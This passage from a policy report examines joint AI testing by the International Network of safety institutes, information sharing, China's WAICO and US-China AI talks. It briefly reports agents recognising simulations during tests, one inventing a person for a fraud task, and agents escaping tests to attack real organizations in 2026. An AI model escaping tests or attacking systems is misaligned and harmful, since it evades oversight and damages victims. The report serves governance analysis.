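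The two judge models did worse than in the chat tests. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case the judges treated an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One applied for a social security number for a person it had invented, then explained that the exercise showed how to simulate a real application. Agents' failures are harder to interpret when they notice the simulation, as was also true of the British institute's accident a year later.

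Having learned from the second exercise, the members used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheets. They also recorded whether each answer was coherent and free of invented details. France found that the judge was told to identify the type of task it was marking, which the testers already knew, so it wrote simpler instructions. These improvements are probably more useful to other testers than the scores, which apply to two unnamed models from 2025.

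### Which settings matter

The hacking part of the third exercise came closest to an experiment on the test itself. The EU AI Office, Britain and Australia ran it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They gave two open-weight models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time.

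Most of the changes made little difference. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of tasks mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode, the easier set.

The number of attempts also affects how institutes should score a model. One agent solved 57% of the Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other did so for 49%. An institute that counts any success in ten attempts would give these models a much higher score than one that allows a single attempt.

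One of the findings is out of date. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gave almost no improvement, and both models improved little beyond 1 million. But in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at far higher token counts on a longer attack, so members would have to keep revising any limit they agreed on.

### Members that do not run models

Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

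Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise it marked and analysed the Swahili answers, and in the third it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own methods. Canada's position was similar, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted to run models.

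A country that only translates and marks a test may not be able to repeat it when a new model appears. Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. In the third exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India was not a member and Kenya had little control over the scoring, so the people most likely to notice these errors could do little to correct them.

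The researchers want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test. This would make an exercise slower and harder to coordinate than one in which a single operator keeps conditions constant on one testing platform. But it would show whether institutes get the same result independently, which members of the Network need to know before they can rely on one another's work. Using open-weight models would make this arrangement fairly easy.

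### What members can share

The joint tests mostly avoided confidentiality problems by using open-weight models and public tasks. Deciding what to share about an unreleased closed model is harder. Thurnherr considers this from the position of the British and American institutes, which get early access because the leading developers are in their countries or work closely with them. She proposes that they ask whether a piece of information includes a developer's proprietary material, and whether a leak would help someone build a more capable model or misuse one.

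| Information | Her advice | Case for sharing | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards, testing software, lessons from running an institute | Share by default | Saves work and makes results easier to compare | Every institute may copy the same mistake |
| Detailed test methods, including elicitation | Decide case by case | More institutes could run the tests | Attackers could use the same techniques |
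| Test results, after the model's release | Decide case by case | Gives governments a common picture of the risks | Details may upset developers or guide rivals |
| Test results, before release | Withhold by default | Other governments could prepare | Developers may stop cooperating; rivals gain from a leak |
| Access to an unreleased model | Withhold by default | Others could test it in their own languages | More people could leak or steal it |
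| Reports of cyberattacks on developers | Withhold by default | Prepares others for the misuse of a stolen model | Reveals the developer's weaknesses |

For the most sensitive kinds, she allows for sharing with a few trusted allies. The joint test of Kimi K3 by the American and British institutes is an example. But Moonshot was about to publish that model anyway, so the test is weak evidence that the two institutes would share findings on an unreleased American model.

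Thurnherr's distinction between results before and after release makes sense for protecting developers, but it is unsatisfactory for the other members. A government that hears about a dangerous ability only after the launch has lost its best chance to warn its hospitals and banks. An institute could instead briefly warn the other members before release about the type of risk and its severity, without sharing the method or the detailed score. Thurnherr allows for something similar with cyberattacks, where she thinks less detailed reports might be safe to share.

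She expected the main obstacles to be leaks and the loss of developers' trust. The White House's short-lived request in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British institute showed that a government can also be an obstacle. If the US government hesitates to let its closest partner see a model, it is unlikely to share one with nine other members.

The members have not settled the question, which they listed among five open questions in February 2026 in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute later argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding data sets on weapons and hacking and details of successful jailbreaks. This is close to Thurnherr's advice on methods, but it does not settle who should see the results of a test on an unreleased model.

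### The first guide to good practice

The February text also listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state what a test is for, make it repeatable, report uncertainty and consider other languages and cultures. The point about languages reflects what the joint tests found. Members had planned to meet again at the AI summit in India that month.

In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul, beside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. France's institute also published advice for testers with little money, suggesting that they start with light tests and first ask what decision the results would change. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting and members' related papers.

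NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software or another model can mark. It tells them to score every model by the same rules but allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to find each one's full ability. It also tells them to check automatic marking against human judgments on a representative sample, and the Japanese results show why that check matters.

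The guide leaves out red teaming, agents, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These subjects include most of what governments want to know about dangerous models, so the guide will help a new evaluator run a competent benchmark but not judge whether a model is safe to release. Members planned to work on agents next.

### The American role

The United States helped lead the pilot in November 2024 but did not take part in the third exercise in July 2025, although that exercise's hacking tests used the US center's version of Cybench. The United States remained in the Network, and its center hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025.

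The center's stated reasons for taking part have changed, however. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it promises to advocate for American interests and says its participation should "counter authoritarian influence". The British announcement of the new name two months earlier was about public trust and AI adoption. Members with these different aims can still agree on how to run a benchmark, which may be one reason the Network now concentrates on measurement.

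American influence is strongest in the guidance. The Network's guide builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, the US center's draft on benchmarks, and refers readers to it for details. This saves other countries from writing their own rules from scratch, but it also makes them depend on a draft that the US center can revise without them.

Of the things it promised in 2024, the Network has done best at sharing tools and methods. Members have published their translated prompts for the chat tests, and the later exercise corrected faults in the earlier one. There is much less public evidence that members share the results of domestic evaluations through the Network, though they may do so privately. None of the three published exercises is known to have tested an unreleased frontier model.

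## How China works with other countries from outside the network

China had not joined the International Network by July 2026, twenty months after the members first met. It deals with foreign AI testers mainly through individual institutes and scientists. That month it founded an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Two months later it agreed with the United States to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

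### Why China is not a member

The lack of an institute may have slowed China down in 2024, but it cannot explain why China was still absent in 2026. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, three months after the San Francisco meeting, and until then several Chinese bodies were competing for the role. However, the network's members did not require a country to have an institute before joining. France and Australia were founding members, although France announced INESIA two months after the meeting and Australia announced its institute a year after it.

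There is better evidence that some members want to work only with like-minded governments. The US center's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence through the Network would be hard to reconcile with inviting China. Other members may be more open. According to Singer and colleagues, Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite considerable controversy because it thought China's presence was critical. Individual Chinese experts also attended some sessions in San Francisco. India's absence suggests that politics is not the only reason countries stay outside the Network.

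DigiChina suggested that Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. This would fit their silence in the autumn of 2024, but a slow decision in Beijing would too, so the explanation remains a guess.

China has a well-documented preference for the United Nations, and CnAISDA's founding proposals give the UN the central role. But Singer and colleagues saw the association as a sign that China would discuss frontier AI elsewhere. WAICO is also separate from the UN, although its founding agreement commits it to supporting the UN's work. China evidently accepts some forums outside the UN, but it may be reluctant to join one that other governments designed without it.

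### Institutes, scientists and companies

The British institute has approached Chinese organizations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red teaming. Singer and colleagues mention both contacts but don't describe any results. Singapore is well placed to connect China with the Network because it has helped lead all three of the Network's published joint tests. Singapore's testers could learn from BAAI how Chinese researchers attack a model in Mandarin, which would be useful in the Network's multilingual tests.

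Chinese scientists also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, the research summary led by Yoshua Bengio. Three of them helped oversee the 2025 edition, including Zeng Yi, who sat on the expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. This kind of cooperation is fairly easy because nobody has to reveal a secret test or commit a government to anything.

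Andrew Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists. In October 2023, participants signed a statement in Oxford that called coordinated global action on safety research and governance "critical". Singer and colleagues counted three IDAIS statements by June 2025, two of which Xue Lan had signed. Xue and Yao also co-wrote an article in *Science* with Western researchers that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The scientists met again in London in April 2026.

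Participants in these dialogues speak as individuals, so they can agree on warnings that their governments might not sign, but they cannot promise that a laboratory will share a test or that a ministry will act on one. Their influence depends on persuading officials at home. Xue has a better chance than most of doing so because he advises China's cabinet.

The Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments during the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu, another Chinese company, had already signed them.

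### Obstacles to technical work

BAAI, Singapore's partner in red teaming, is on the US Entity List, which discourages American institutes from discussing test methods with it. The listing can also affect a foreign institute that passes American technology to BAAI.

Other obstacles would remain even if the United States removed BAAI from the list. American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could accidentally improve Chinese capabilities that have military uses, and members of Congress have proposed restricting joint AI research. Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that there was little American interest in dealing with CnAISDA. The association also lacked staff in 2025, so a foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would have had to arrange it with one of its members.

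### What WAICO is for

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai.

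The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among Waico's original signatories. China has since invited some of them. The Brussels news site Rapporteur reported an offer to the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. China's ambassador in Washington publicly asked the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Both have instead backed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips.

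Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, describes the agreement article by article. Its four aims are to make human-centered AI available to everyone, expand cooperation under fair conditions, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and deal with AI's risks together. WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating rules and technical standards.

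Magliveras does not list model testing among WAICO's functions. Members could share advice on testing as "best practices", and a council of member states could add a testing unit later, since it can create subsidiary bodies. Members would still need access to models, and nothing in his account suggests that WAICO could demand it from a developer.

The council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 members will make a quorum, and 18 votes will be enough if only those 26 attend and all of them vote. Member states pay annual contributions, but the council may also accept money from companies and individuals if this does not distort the organization's aims. That condition would be important if WAICO tested the products of a company that funded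 it.

WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin legally. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect on 26 November. A third country may have ratified the agreement by then, or only the decree may be in force.

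WAICO's early work has little to do with dangerous models. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping promised these countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI weather-warning system, according to China Economic Review. At a Beijing meeting that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit, Iranian officials proposed a WAICO department for AI ethics.

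WAICO could still affect how governments judge AI. Officials who learn about AI from Chinese trainers and use Chinese systems may well adopt Chinese standards too. Kenya, for example, belongs to both WAICO and the International Network, so it could encounter both approaches.

### Whether WAICO has replaced the association

In September 2025 the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted that the planned organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. So far the two have done different work.

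| | CnAISDA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | February 2025 | July 2026 |
| Members | Eight Chinese institutions | 38 countries have signed |
| Legal form | Unclear | Intergovernmental organization under a treaty |
| Main subject | Risks of advanced AI | Access to AI, training, coordination of rules |
| Foreign contacts | Experts and officials, including from Britain and the United States | Governments, mostly of developing countries |
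| Role in testing | Its members test models | None among its listed functions |

The prediction was right about political importance. China's foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement and Xi announced the organization, but no minister is known to have spoken at CnAISDA's launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that WAICO would answer the call of the Global South.

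WAICO has not taken over discussions with the countries that test frontier models. British and American officials or delegates attended CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue in the week of the signing. Those two governments have not joined WAICO, so China would need another channel to them even if WAICO grew large. CnAISDA might still fade away if direct talks with Washington provide that channel.

### The talks with Washington

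American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed a few days later to set up a channel on AI safety. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

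In a speech reported on 11 November by the Russian state agency Sputnik, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen later that month.

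Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

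It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session by the end of November. The presidents met for only an hour and also discussed Taiwan and trade, so they are very unlikely to have had the technical exchange that Bessent described. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

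It is also unclear which agencies will do the work. Bessent has been the main public voice on the American side, and the two countries' trade teams held the September discussions. In the remarks Sputnik reported, he mentioned neither the US center nor CnAISDA. Trade negotiators can set up a channel for warnings, but they would need specialists to compare tests. The US center has such specialists, as do CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in China.

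Tensions between the US and China could interrupt this work. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The department also houses the US center, so it could be limiting Chinese AI development while its testers advise their Chinese counterparts.

### Whether rivals should cooperate

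Incident warnings are the easiest kind of cooperation to justify. In the summer of 2026, agents built on American models escaped from tests and attacked real organizations. If one had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A warning that gave the time of the attack, listed the computers involved and explained that nobody had ordered it could have prevented a dangerous response without revealing how the agent got in.

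A government could abuse the channel by presenting a deliberate attack as an accident, but the other government could check the details against its own records. A more practical problem is that a government can pass on only what it knows, and developers have sometimes been slow to notice what their own agents did.

Shared tests are harder to defend. Singer and colleagues report American fears of improving China's dual-use abilities, and a test could do this in several ways. Techniques that help testers draw out a model's full hacking ability would also help an attacker. A developer could train its next model on a set of difficult hacking tasks, especially if software marks the answers automatically. Even the questions in a weapons test may show which steps specialists consider difficult.

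Testers could avoid most of these dangers by using published tasks and open-weight models, as the International Network did. Both sides already do some of this work alone. The US center tests downloaded Chinese models, and Beijing-AISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Direct contact would help them catch mistakes. A Chinese tester who knew GLM-5.3, for example, might have spotted sooner why Japan's institute first scored it far too low. American findings about Chinese models would also be harder to dismiss as trade propaganda if a Chinese institute had reproduced them.

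Loss of control may be the best subject for joint tests. Testing whether an agent accepts a command to stop reveals much less to an attacker than testing whether it can make a weapon, and both governments say they want people to remain in control. But a more controllable agent is also more useful to a rival's companies and armed forces. Helping a rival despite this makes most sense to people who see a serious danger that its agents will escape and do damage across borders.

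An exchange would also be unequal. American testers can already examine China's open-weight models without giving anything in return, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models. An equal exchange would therefore require the United States to offer more access than it needs from China. It seems unlikely to do so soon, given that the White House was briefly reluctant to let even the British institute test new models.

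Singer and colleagues suggest relying less on formal arrangements and letting each country adopt safety ideas for its own reasons. The Chinese company pledges of December 2024, for example, borrowed from the Seoul commitments without any treaty or exchange of secrets. This approach works for ideas that anyone can publish, such as safety teams and red teaming. But a government dealing with an escaped AI agent from another country would still need someone to call in the country where it was built.
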